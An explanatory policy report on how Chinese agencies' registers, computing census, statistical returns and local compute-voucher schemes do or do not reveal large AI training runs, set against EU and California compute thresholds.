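# What the Chinese government can see of large AI training runs through its oversight of computing centres

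## What it means for a government to see a training run

Since 2021 the Chinese state has planned, registered, subsidised and connected the country's computing centres through several overlapping programmes. Officials in Beijing receive more data every year on which centres exist, what equipment they hold and how busy they are. It is unclear whether any of those data would show that a particular company is training a particular large AI model. Almost all the programmes are industrial policy, designed to keep expensive equipment in use and steer investment, not to monitor AI developers.

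A training run is the continuous use of many AI chips, usually for weeks, to produce one model. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, and one such operation is a FLOP. The chips' speed is measured in the similarly named PFLOPS (10^15 operations a second) and EFLOPS (10^18 operations a second). Chinese documents shorten PFLOPS to "P" and usually state AI capacity at FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. They call a data centre built around AI chips an "intelligent computing centre".

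Regulators care about the size of a training run because it helps them estimate a model's capability before anyone has used it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, calls it the best proxy for capability available before release. A developer can estimate it in advance, and an outsider such as the company renting out the chips could in principle check it without seeing the model. The study also acknowledges that the link between size and capability has weakened, because developers now improve models considerably after the main run. One round of fine-tuning on the published model Tülu 405B took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly an eighty-thousandth of the original training. The model's average test score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but steps this small can improve particular abilities that matter for risk, and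 a count of operations would not reveal those improvements.

Governments can hold three kinds of record about all this, and much confusion comes from treating one as another.

Capacity data describe a centre's site, owner, chips, racks and power supply. For example, the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports that the province's data administration and its partners counted 284 working data centres at the end of 2025, with a combined capacity of 88.29 EFLOPS, including 65.51 EFLOPS for AI.

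Customer data show who uses a centre, how much they rent and how heavily they use it. For example, an official with customer data might know that one company rented 5,000 chips from 1 March to 29 April and that the chips were working 90% of the time. A centre's allocation rate is the share of its capacity that customers have rented, whether or not they are using it. The utilisation rate is the share of time or capacity in which the rented chips are working.

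Run data identify a training run's developer, start, length, total FLOP and resulting model. In the same example, the official would learn from run data that the company spent those 60 days training its next language model and used 10^25 FLOP. Without them, the official would know only that the rental was large and busy, and would have to guess its purpose, because the company could equally have spent the two months answering chatbot users' questions or running dozens of small experiments. A company that trains on its own chips may have no landlord to keep customer data.

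### Two sizes that laws already use

Two run sizes, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, serve as yardsticks because legislators in Europe and the United States have written them into law.

The lower threshold comes from the EU's AI Act. A general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer takes on extra duties. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, keeps that number, though the Commission can change it by delegated act. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building such a model, and that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's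 first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. The Commission can therefore legally obtain data about training runs from developers, without relying on a register of computing centres.

The higher figure, 10^26 operations, comes from California's SB 53. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm's guide to the statute, describes its targets as developers that have trained or are training a model with more than that many operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026. IAPP's *The new frontier* recounts that New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026, bringing it close to California's version. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some critics worry companies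 will stop just short of 10^26 operations to escape the duties. To catch this, a regulator would need fairly exact totals of the operations used in training.

Exact totals are hard to get, partly because the legal quantity differs from what a meter on a cluster would measure. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) asks for the cumulative computation used to build a model. This includes the main run, later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (text that another model writes for use in training), even samples the developer discarded. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger "teacher" model from which the new one learned. The included and excluded work can all happen on the same chips in the same month. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported number and lets developers choose their method.

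### From operations to machines

The simplest method multiplies four numbers, and the Commission's guidelines and Erben and colleagues give the same formula:

C = N × H × L × U

C is the total FLOP, N the number of chips, H the peak speed of one chip, L the length of the run in seconds and U the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. One of the Commission's examples is a small language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips averaged half of peak speed, the training run used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

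U, the fraction of the chips' peak computing speed that a run achieves, stays well below one because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Erben and colleagues estimate that language model training usually achieves 20% to 60% of peak, and that a leading run usually lasts two to four months.

If a training run lasts 60 days (5.184 million seconds) and averages 40% of its cluster's peak speed, 10^25 FLOP requires a peak of 10^25 ÷ (5,184,000 × 0.4), or about 4.82 × 10^18 operations a second (4,820 PFLOPS). A run of 10^26 FLOP needs ten times that, 48,200 PFLOPS. An H100 delivers close to one PFLOPS at FP16, so the two clusters would hold roughly 4,800 and 48,000 H100s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B falls between them, with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training on 16,384 H100s.

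Both examples are small relative to the national total. Industry ministry officials said at a briefing that China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026). The state news agency Xinhua (2026) adds that this figure is for FP16. The smaller example would occupy about 0.2% of this capacity and the larger about 2.2%, though these shares would change considerably under different assumptions about the run.

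| Assumptions | Peak speed for 10^25 FLOP | Share of June 2026 capacity | Peak speed for 10^26 FLOP | Share of June 2026 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of peak, 60 days | 4,820 PFLOPS | 0.22% | 48,200 PFLOPS | 2.2% |
| 20% of peak, 60 days | 9,650 PFLOPS | 0.44% | 96,500 PFLOPS | 4.4% |
| 60% of peak, 120 days | 1,610 PFLOPS | 0.07% | 16,100 PFLOPS | 0.7% |

The shares are also shrinking as China adds computing capacity. The ministry's total was 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 (Gu, 2025, *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*) and 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September 2026 (周 and 赵, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*). The two examples take 0.19% and 1.9% of the September 2026 total. The plan for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS.

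A national total is too coarse to reveal a single training run. There is also a second total, from a separate agency, the National Data Administration, which put capacity at 2.4 million PFLOPS, or 2,400 EFLOPS, for the same date in June 2026. The Internet Info Agency (2026) attributes this count to the head of the National Institute of Data Development. The two totals differ by about 215 EFLOPS, which is more than the capacity of four clusters of the 10^26 size. They had almost agreed a year earlier, when the data agency's chief announced 780,000 PFLOPS in August 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). Differences in coverage or method could explain the divergence, but neither agency has publicly reconciled the figures. Still, the United States government publishes no single national figure, according to The Star's *China's dark compute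 power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026).

Capacity data are more useful when broken down by centre. In June 2026 the ministry counted 52 intelligent computing facilities with more than 10,000 accelerator cards each. Ten thousand cards as fast as the H100, running at 40% of peak, would complete 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. Cards that perform 300 trillion operations a second, the speed the Commission assumes for Nvidia's older A100, would take 96 days, which is still an ordinary length for a run. Most or all of the 52 could therefore host a run above the European threshold, provided one customer had the whole facility. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 H100s more than nine months. Officials can learn from a list of sites and chips where a very large run could physically happen, but not whether one is under way.

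Customer data would narrow the estimate further, but it might not show whether a run exceeded the European threshold. If the company with 5,000 chips for 60 days were using H100s, its run could total at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with every chip at peak speed. Language models usually achieve 20% to 60% of peak, so the likely total is between about 5 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25. The European threshold is in the middle of that range, so even an official with a complete rental record could not tell whether the run exceeded it.

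The utilisation rate would not settle the question either. A chip can be counted as working all day and still deliver only 40% of its peak performance, because the time it spends waiting on memory during a job counts as work. The ministry's headline rate is an even less direct measure, since the 71.4% it announced for June 2026 covers racks, the frames that hold the servers, rather than chips.

Many chips run about twice as fast in FP8, an 8-bit number format, as in FP16, and the European Commission counts operations in all formats equally. A centre listed at 4,820P on the usual FP16 basis could therefore finish a run of 10^25 operations in about a month if the developer trained in FP8 at the same fraction of peak speed.

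Erben and colleagues would calculate the size of a run from chip-usage logs for the whole period, the fraction of peak speed the chips achieved, and their rated speed in the number format used. They would accept averages, because something fails about every half hour on a cluster of 100,000 chips and individual logs become unmanageable. Size can also be calculated from the model. For the common kind of language model, total FLOP is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. But developers guard parameter and token counts more closely than hardware usage, and computing centres don't need those counts to bill their customers.

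### Who does what in the Chinese state

Six sets of institutions recur in what follows.

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the central planning ministry, with a say over where large infrastructure goes and how much energy it may use.
- The National Data Administration, founded in 2023 under the NDRC, coordinates the national computing network and the "East Data, West Computing" project, which moves computing work from the crowded east to data centres further west.
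- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecoms and data-centre operators and has its own scheme for monitoring computing centres and connecting them to one another.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is MIIT's research academy, and its publications, such as CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) on the market for AI computing services, supply much of the vocabulary that officials use.
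- The Cyberspace Administration of China is the internet regulator and leads on the rules for generative AI.
- Provincial and city bureaus count local centres, as Jiangsu's does, and hand out subsidies: in Beijing, city and district authorities jointly issue compute vouchers, which pay part of a user's bill for rented computing power, according to the Beijing government's *Value Added in Beijing's Digital Economy Sector Grows by 7.8 Percent* (2026).

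The NDRC, the data administration, MIIT and the local bureaus run the infrastructure programmes, with technical support from CAICT. They also operate the monitoring platforms that now collect data from centres across the country. The Cyberspace Administration is the main regulator of models, although the NDRC and MIIT co-signed its 2023 measures on generative AI.

Those measures apply to services that a company offers to the public in China. A developer can finish a training run of any size before it has a service to submit for review, and a model kept for internal use may never be reviewed. During the weeks of training, the officials who have data on the machines are those whose job is to fill racks and decide where investment goes.

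## From regional data-centre hubs to a national register, 2021 to 2025

The cities of eastern China generated most of the demand for computing, while the west had spare wind and solar power. In May 2021 the NDRC and its partner ministries responded by proposing a network of regional hubs in *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* (2021), an implementation plan for computing hubs. They also wanted to stop local governments from rushing to build more than anyone needed. The project became known as "East Data, West Computing". 劉 (2021), who summarised the plan for the Japanese bank Mizuho, lists nine tasks, one of which was for officials to monitor energy consumption.

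The NDRC and other departments approved hubs in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia in December 2021. In *Four national computing hubs set to foster growth*, Fan (2022) reported that four more followed in February 2022: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Hong Kong, and Chengdu-Chongqing. Within the eight hubs, planners marked out ten districts, called clusters, where large data centres are supposed to go (Huanqiu, 2022). They are Zhangjiakou, Wuhu, a zone on the edge of Shanghai, Shaoguan, Tianfu, Chongqing, Gui'an, Horinger, Qingyang and Zhongwei.

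China Daily (2022) reported that the four northern and western hubs were meant to take jobs that can wait, such as offline analysis and backup, while the other four would serve users who need fast connections, such as factories and remote doctors. Training an AI model can wait, because no user needs an answer during the run. If the policy works, many of the largest AI clusters should end up in a few districts that central planners chose.

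Later in 2021 the NDRC set numerical targets in document 1742, *贯彻落实碳达峰碳中和目标要求 推动数据中心和5G等新型基础设施绿色高质量发展实施方案*, a plan for greener data centres and 5G networks. New large centres should in principle go inside the hub clusters, where they could get help obtaining an energy quota. Outside the hubs, local governments were not to offer new centres land or tax breaks. The NDRC capped the power usage effectiveness (PUE) of new large centres at 1.3, and their average in the hubs had to be below 1.25. PUE is a centre's total electricity consumption divided by that of its computing equipment, so at 1.3 cooling and other overheads add 30%.

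Officials were already worried about empty data centres, which they track by rack use (上架率). An official glossary on the Beijing government's website defines this as the number of racks in use divided by the total. Rack use in western data centres was 30%, and the NDRC wanted more than 50% by 2025. It would not support new clusters or large centres in any area where centres at least a year old had rack use below 50%. A rack of AI servers would count the same whether its chips were training a model or idle.

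### What a project had to disclose

The central government applies its rules to data-centre projects mainly through an energy review before construction. The NDRC and other agencies tightened this review in July 2024 with *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), an action plan for low-carbon data centres. Reviewers were to examine a project's energy efficiency closely and treat its renewable-power target and plan as an important part of the review. Builders also had to use servers that met set efficiency standards and faced closer assessment of their water use. By the end of 2025, new large centres had to reach a PUE of 1.25 or lower, and projects in the hubs 1.2 or lower. Rack use nationwide had to reach at least 60%.

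An official can learn from such a file where a centre will stand and how much power it will need, well before anyone installs a chip. The NDRC did not require sponsors to name future tenants or describe the computing they would do. It did tell local officials to speed up energy reviews for AI centres in a national plan for major AI facilities. Planners therefore know about the biggest state-backed AI projects early.

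### The plan and the opinions of 2023

In October 2023, MIIT and five other bodies, including the central bank and the party's cyberspace office, issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which covers the whole sector. It ends with eight indicators and a target for each year.

| Indicator | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing capacity (EFLOPS) | 220 | 260 | 300 |
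| Intelligent computing centres | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| AI share of capacity | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Key sites with optical transport networks | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Use of newer network technologies such as SRv6 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Hub data centres meeting the delay standard between clusters | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Storage capacity (exabytes) | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Advanced share of storage | 25% | 28% | 30% |

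All eight measure what the country has built or connected, not how much of it is used. *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025), by MIIT's research academy CAICT, reports 230 EFLOPS and 60 intelligent computing centres for 2023, twice the plan's target number of centres.

In several short passages on monitoring, MIIT called for closer tracking of rack use, which the English translation misleadingly renders as "availability rates", and a stronger case for new projects in areas where use was below 50%. It also wanted a mechanism for monitoring the networks between centres. The clause that mattered most for later events was "We must improve Chinese compute platform construction and data collection mechanisms". This platform is the China Computing Platform, the ministry's system for registering and monitoring computing centres. MIIT also wanted network traffic and activity logs analysed to detect cyberattacks,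 although such logs could also show a good deal about customers.

In December 2023 the NDRC, the National Data Administration and three other authorities issued document 1779, their opinions on a national integrated computing network. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reported that a preliminary system should be in place by the end of 2025. The South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year in data power push* reported that by then the hubs were to supply most of the country's computing power and draw at least 80% of their electricity from green sources.

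In *促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运*, an interview that Huanqiu carried, a data administration official explained the opinions and discussed scheduling, which means sending a customer's job to whichever centre has room for it. The government would build "a nationally integrated system of computing scheduling platforms" by linking regional, provincial and city ones. A platform needs data on how much capacity is free at each centre and how much each job requires. Scheduling can therefore produce customer data, which an inventory of buildings cannot, but only for jobs that pass through the platform, and a company that contracts directly with a centre doesn't need to use one.

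### How a centre gets onto the register

The national register of data centres goes back at least to document 1742, in which the NDRC told every locality to list each data centre above 100 standard racks, finished or under construction, with its size, rack use and energy consumption. Chinese rules measure the size of data centres in standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts. Localities had to send the list to the NDRC, MIIT and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Office by the end of each year. That office has the same staff and premises as the Cyberspace Administration, according to a translator's note to MIIT's action plan. On paper, the Cyberspace Administration, which is the main regulator of AI models, has therefore been due a yearly list of these data centres since 2021.

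Any single site that could host a large training run would exceed the threshold of 100 standard racks. If an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, 100 standard racks can power roughly 190 H100s. A 60-day run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 4,800 H100s, which would need about 6.2 megawatts, or 2,500 standard racks.

MIIT collects the information through provincial and city departments, and Shanghai's notices show how the method changed. In January 2024 Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatisation (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2024), the city's industry bureau, sent out separate forms for centres in use, under construction, planned and at the network edge. Companies returned them by e-mail and on stamped paper. A year later the procedure had moved online, as the commission set out in *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025):

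1. MIIT's general office issues a notice ordering the survey. For the 2024 round this was its notice 492 of 2024.
2. The local department passes the order to operators, which Shanghai's commission did on 6 January 2025.
3. Each operator opens the registration system of the China Computing Platform and enters every centre above 100 standard racks separately, updating the indicators.
4. The operator completes the entries by the local deadline. In Shanghai this was 13 January, a week after the date of the notice.

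The procedure is an administrative inventory. It is not a licence, because the commission did not make an entry in the inventory a condition for permission to build or run a centre. It does not appear to be a formal filing either, since the commission mentioned no certificate or filing number for operators to obtain. Its legal basis also differs from that of a statistical return, because the commission relied on a ministry notice rather than the Statistics Law.

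The commission named no penalty for failing to register. A large commercial centre would still find it hard to stay off the register unnoticed, because local officials handle its energy review and, in Shanghai, the commission's 2025 energy inspections cover data centres with more than 800 standard racks. To spot a missing centre, those officials would have to compare their lists with the register.

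### The census of 31 March 2025

Three months after that survey, the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration jointly ordered a national census of computing power. In a notice dated 17 April 2025, Shanghai's commission passed the order on to telecom operators, cloud companies and companies with computing infrastructure. The commission wanted a full picture of the city's computing capacity, structure and investment to plan sites better and match supply with demand.

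All answers had to describe the position at midnight on 31 March 2025. The census covered general and AI computing facilities that companies had built, were building or intended to build. The commission listed these subjects:

- basic details of the facility, and the investment in it
- its construction and operation
- computing resources and total capacity
- rack use and the number of standard racks
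- the number of chips and the domestic share of them
- designed PUE and the share of green electricity

The chip questions improved on the list that the NDRC had ordered in 2021, which described buildings by racks and energy. Officials cannot tell from a rack count whether a hall holds web servers or AI accelerators. With the number of chips and the total capacity, they can estimate the average speed of a chip and from that the largest run a site could support. For example, a centre that reported 5,000 AI chips and 5,000P at FP16 could just support a 60-day run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. Officials could use the answers on unfinished and planned centres to make the same estimate for those sites. The domestic share mattered because American export controls had made the supply of foreign chips uncertain.

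The subjects that the commission named all describe the facility. None covers customers' names or the work the chips were doing. The list ended with the equivalent of "and other content", so the form may have contained further columns, and "construction and operation" could include the share of capacity that a centre had rented out.

A census of this kind is also limited to a single date. Figures for 31 March would not reflect a 60-day run that began on 1 April, and a run already under way would at most add to the number of racks in use.

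Companies had until 22 April, five days after the date of the notice, to deliver two stamped paper copies and a USB stick. Each return was final unless special circumstances applied, and operators had to keep the data confidential.

### What companies tell the data administration

The National Data Administration separately collects information from companies rather than data centres. It began with a survey in early 2024, for which Chongqing's industry commission (2024) told local AI developers, internet platforms and others to fill in the form for their type of business on a national website. By January 2025 the administration had made the survey a yearly return under the Statistics Law, with rules in *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025). Companies report by 28 February on the previous calendar year.

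An AI developer would normally fill in the form for "data service" companies, which covers software and information businesses that have at least 20 million yuan in revenue and spend at least 10% of it on developing data technology and products. These companies report their computing capacity, the share of their servers built for AI, the number of their large models and the volume of data they used to develop AI. This information comes closer to describing training than anything in the register or the census, because it links a named developer to both computing power and models.

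The definitions weaken that connection. A "large model" is any model with more than about 100 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is about 4,000 times that size, so the count mixes frontier systems with models that a university group could train in an afternoon. "Computing capacity" means only capacity the company has built for itself. Only national and key state laboratories have to report how much they rent, so a developer that trains entirely on rented chips could truthfully report very little capacity.

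A statistician could not work out the size of a run from the answers either, because the administration does not ask for parameter or token counts. It does collect the volume of AI data in terabytes, but as one yearly total for all of a company's models, including data used in testing.

The law also bars officials from using answers that identify a respondent for any purpose other than statistics. The data administration could publish a national count of large models, but it could not lawfully give one company's form to a regulator looking for an unreported training run.

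### How accurate the figures are

All three collections rely on what companies report about themselves. For the census, Shanghai's commission made each company primarily responsible for the data it reported and promised a system for tracing errors and holding people to account, but it did not specify a fine. The yearly return has firmer legal support because the Statistics Law forbids companies from giving false or incomplete answers, answering late or refusing to answer.

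Some operators and local governments have a reason to exaggerate rack use, because an area where it falls below 50% can lose the chance to build more large centres. Near that threshold, a few percentage points can affect a great deal of investment. The NDRC evidently expected some cheating on energy savings, since it told inspectors in its July 2024 plan to act against faked ones. That does not prove that anyone inflated rack use or chip counts, but the same centres and local governments supply those figures as well as the energy data.

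Electricity use provides a rough check on reported rack use. CAICT's *中国绿色算力发展研究报告（2024年）* (2024) says China's 8.1 million standard racks consumed 150 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, or about 2.1 kilowatts per rack. If the average PUE was 1.5, the computing equipment drew about 1.4 kilowatts per rack, or 56% of the 2.5 kilowatts that define a standard rack. That is plausible for a country trying to raise rack use to 60%. Officials could repeat the calculation for a single centre using its electricity bill, and would notice if a centre claimed full racks but used a third of the expected power. The national check loses its value if CAICT estimated the electricity figure from the number of racks.

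Capacity is easier to inflate without lying, because the figure depends on how companies count it. Nvidia's A100 performs 19.5 trillion operations a second in the 32-bit format FP32 and 312 trillion in FP16 on its specialised circuits. The data administration asks for capacity in trillions of operations a second in the yearly company return but does not specify the format, so two companies with identical machines could honestly report figures that differ by a factor of 16.

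The question about AI servers has a similar flaw. Centrally controlled state-owned enterprises count machines to calculate the share of their servers that are AI servers, but data service companies must divide the storage space on their AI servers by the storage space on all their servers. A developer with thousands of AI chips and a large archive on ordinary servers could correctly report a low AI share.

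### Machines missing from the count

CAICT's two totals for national computing capacity show how much a count of facilities can miss. One covers the computing centres in operation, and the other covers the servers that manufacturers have shipped over six years.

| Year | Counted by facility | Counted by equipment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 180 EFLOPS | 302 EFLOPS | 122 EFLOPS |
| 2023 | 230 EFLOPS | 435 EFLOPS | 205 EFLOPS |

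The 2022 figures come from CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书（2023年）* (2023) and the 2023 figures from its January 2025 report. If the two methods use the same number format, facilities accounted for 60% of the equipment in 2022 and 53% in 2023. Some of the missing servers may have been in small machine rooms below the registration threshold, and others may have been in storage or already retired.

The difference looks wider still for AI machines. CAICT attributed about 290 EFLOPS, two-thirds of the 2023 equipment total, to AI. Huanqiu's *算力全球第二,数字中国建设基座更稳固* (2025) reports an official national total of 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, of which AI accounted for only 90. That total is consistent with the series that counts facilities. So manufacturers had shipped more than three times as much AI capacity by the end of 2023 as the official total included a year later. Differences in method may explain part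 of this, and own-use clusters, the AI chips that companies use only for their own models, probably explain another part.

MIIT then announced 788 EFLOPS of AI capacity for June 2025, nearly nine times the official figure for six months earlier. New hardware cannot plausibly account for the increase, which equals the FP16 speed of about 700,000 H100s. The simplest explanation for most of it is a switch to measuring in FP16. The spring census, which fell between the two dates, may also have added machines that earlier counts had missed. Comparing the two totals as though they measured the same thing would therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how fast China was adding chips.

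Outsiders have few ways to check the official numbers. The best-known public benchmark is the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, but China has stopped submitting its most advanced machines. The ranking also uses a more demanding number format than MIIT does. When The Star reported MIIT's later total of 1,882 EFLOPS, it estimated that this equalled roughly 120 to 230 EFLOPS in the Top500's format. China's fastest machine on the list was still below 0.1 EFLOPS. A foreign analyst can therefore show that the ranking leaves out most Chinese capacity, but not whether MIIT's total is right.

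### Idle centres

Official sources confirm that many AI centres had too little work, though they are vague about how many. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (November 2025) described large differences in how heavily AI centres were loaded, and said that those built by local governments and state investment platforms in particular needed to deliver more. This is fairly strong evidence of a problem because CAICT is the ministry's own academy, and it concerns the same public centres that appear most readily in official records.

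Cao Zhiguang is a vice-president at the Henan arm of Sugon, the company behind a large supercomputing node in Zhengzhou. He told the Guiyang Daily (2026) that better scheduling had raised the use of resources across its network from under 50% to full load. He has an interest in the success of scheduling, and it is unclear whether his figures measure capacity rented out or chips actually running. The starting figure is still useful evidence, because a company has no obvious motive to exaggerate how idle its partners' machines were.

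Most of the idle centres could not have hidden a very large training run. CAICT says that training a foundation model from scratch takes a cluster with more than 10,000 chips and at least one EFLOPS, while centres with a few hundred PFLOPS are enough for fine-tuning or running finished models. A 300-PFLOPS centre running at 40% of peak would take more than two and a half years to complete 10^25 FLOP. Far fewer sites are large enough for such runs than appear on the register, and officials with chip counts could identify them.

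Idle capacity matters more at those large sites. A developer could rent an unused 10,000-chip centre and start training within weeks, without the construction work or energy review that would normally alert planners. If the servers were already installed and switched on, the centre's rack use might not change.

### What officials could work out by spring 2025

By the end of April 2025, planners could draw on four kinds of record, and only the company return touched on models at all.

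| Record | Timing | Capacity data | Customer data | Information about training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy review | Before construction | Energy efficiency, water use, renewable power | None required | None |
| MIIT register | Every year | Size, rack use, energy consumption | None required | None |
| National census | 31 March 2025 | Chips, domestic share, capacity, racks, investment, power | None among the listed subjects | None |
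| Company return | Every year, by 28 February | Capacity the company built, share of AI servers | Rented capacity, for state laboratories only | Number of large models, volume of AI data |

If a developer had rented 5,000 H100s for 60 days from 1 April 2025 and trained a model with 10^25 FLOP, the register would have shown that the computing centre existed and the census would have shown that it held enough chips, but neither would have identified the developer. In its return the following February, the developer would have left out the rented chips and added one to its number of large models, without giving the model's date or size. The rental dates and the number of chips would have been in the centre's own billing records. MIIT did not order automated monitoring of computing centres until January 2026, when it also ordered better checks on the quality of the data (Huanqiu, 2026).

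## What compute vouchers reveal about their users, 2023 to 2026

Local governments see some of these billing records when they subsidise the rental with compute vouchers. To claim one, a user must show what it rented and, in most cities, what it did with the chips. Beijing has paid such subsidies since 2023. By early 2026 it had spent more than 700 million yuan on nearly 100 firms, according to Xinhua figures in ITA Beijing Office's *Newsletter Information and Communication Technology (ICT)* (2026), an Italian trade bulletin.

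Cities wanted cheaper computing for local developers and more customers for local centres. Xinhua credits Beijing's subsidies with cutting the firms' computing costs by more than 15% and raising utilisation above 85%. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for vouchers as part of its support for the computing industry (廉, 2026). In April 2026, MIIT launched a national action plan to provide cheap computing to smaller users (Trivium China, *MIIT launches campaign to get cheap computing power to SMEs*, 2026).

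### From application to payment

Most vouchers are really refunds. The user rents the chips, pays the provider and then claims part of the money back. Shenzhen's "training vouchers" work more like a discount coupon:

1. A developer signs a contract with a provider on the approved list of the city's Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau.
2. The developer sends the bureau the contract. The bureau reviews the application, publishes the proposed award for comment and issues a voucher.
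3. The provider supplies the computing power, and the developer pays whatever the voucher does not cover.
4. The provider redeems the voucher under the bureau's *2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026), a guide for providers, by submitting invoices, bank transfers, records of the service and interim results of the training.

The bureau therefore gets documents about the same job from both parties. It can also learn about a training run before it ends, because it receives the contract first. Jiangxi province likewise collects the contract first and proof of payment later.

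Local governments fund the vouchers. Shenzhen pays from its research budget, Jiangxi uses provincial funds for industry and the digital economy, and in Xiamen the city and its districts split the cost.

Voucher terms vary a good deal. Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatisation opened its 2026 round with *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), a notice that also covers subsidies for model access and training data. The table compares it with Shenzhen's application guide of October 2025, Xiamen's notice of May 2024 (expired at the end of 2025) and Jiangxi's voucher rules (in force since 6 August 2026). The last row comes from *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026), a guide to the vouchers of E-Town, a development zone in Beijing.

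| Scheme | Share of the bill | Yearly cap per user | Eligible users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | No rate in the notice | No cap in the notice | Organisations operating in the city that develop or apply large models or agents |
| Shenzhen | Up to 50%, or 60% for firms under a year old | 10 million yuan | Companies, universities and research institutes spending at least 500,000 yuan a year |
| Xiamen | Up to 50% | 1 million yuan | Companies spending at least 50,000 yuan a year |
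| Jiangxi | Up to 20% | 1 million yuan | Companies, universities and research institutes |
| Beijing E-Town | Up to 30% of GPU rental | 20 million yuan | Companies, public institutions and social organisations |

Companies based in Shanghai's large-model incubator need a letter of recommendation from its operator, and the city's template for that letter leaves a blank for the operator to fill in the percentage rate. Yicai Global (2026) reported in July that a separate Shanghai measure offers much more, up to 40 million yuan, to companies that lease third-party computing power to build industrial AI models and agents.

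### The application documents

Every scheme requires some proof of who the applicant is, but the cities differ widely in how closely they look at the computing itself.

| Scheme | Company papers | Rental and payment | Use of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Signed pledge, list of core research staff, letter of recommendation for incubator tenants | Accountant's audit report with contracts, accounting vouchers, bank receipts and the provider's settlement statements | Description of each model and task, table of individual jobs, log files |
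| Shenzhen, from the user | Application form, licence, financial audit, tax certificate, staff qualifications and proof of local employment, pledge, consent to a computing audit, any ethics approval | Contract with the price | Training content in the contract, statement on the use scenario |
| Shenzhen, from the provider | Application form, financial audit, tax certificate, pledge, consent to a computing audit, any ethics approval | Invoices and bank transfers | Records of the service, interim training results |
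| Xiamen, 2025 form | Company profile, staff numbers, revenue, pledge | None on this form | Purpose and scenario, circumstances of use |
| Jiangxi | Registration on the provincial platform, pledge | Contract, settlement details, proof of payment | Proof of use |

The contracts, invoices and settlement statements are customer data. Shanghai's audit report, for example, has a separate line for each provider and type of chip, with the quantity, the months of rental and the amount paid. Its sample entries include Nvidia's A100 and H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B. The national register and the topics listed for the census included no comparable data.

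Xiamen's form also produces customer data, but the data is less structured because applicants describe the purpose and circumstances of use in open text boxes. A company could write that it had fine-tuned a customer-service model, and officials would know roughly why it needed the chips but not the model's size or the dates of the run. Jiangxi does not define "proof of use", so what it receives may depend on the applicant.

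Shenzhen's vouchers reveal more about the work being done. They cover pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the inference needed to test a partly trained model. The bureau's *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点* (2026), a checklist for reviewers, makes a description of the work in the contract a condition of the award. An official with the file can therefore usually rule out that the rented chips were answering chatbot users' questions. The bureau does not require the number of parameters or tokens. It may receive exact hours of use in the service records, because its 2025 entry rules require providers to have a platform that logs how much computing each customer uses.

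### Shanghai's table of training jobs

The Shanghai template comes closest to collecting data on individual runs. Applicants list every job separately, with its name, the model's parameter count, the number of tokens, the type and number of chips, the start and end times to the second, and the name of the log file. They must bring the logs and software for searching them to the review meeting, so that reviewers can check any entry on the spot.

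The commission filled in the template with an example. A company rents 128 Nvidia A800 chips for 90 days (11,520 chip-days) and uses 88.46% of those chip-days. Its first job runs on 72 chips from 2 a.m. on 1 January 2025 until 11 p.m. on 20 February, training a model with 8 × 7 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens.

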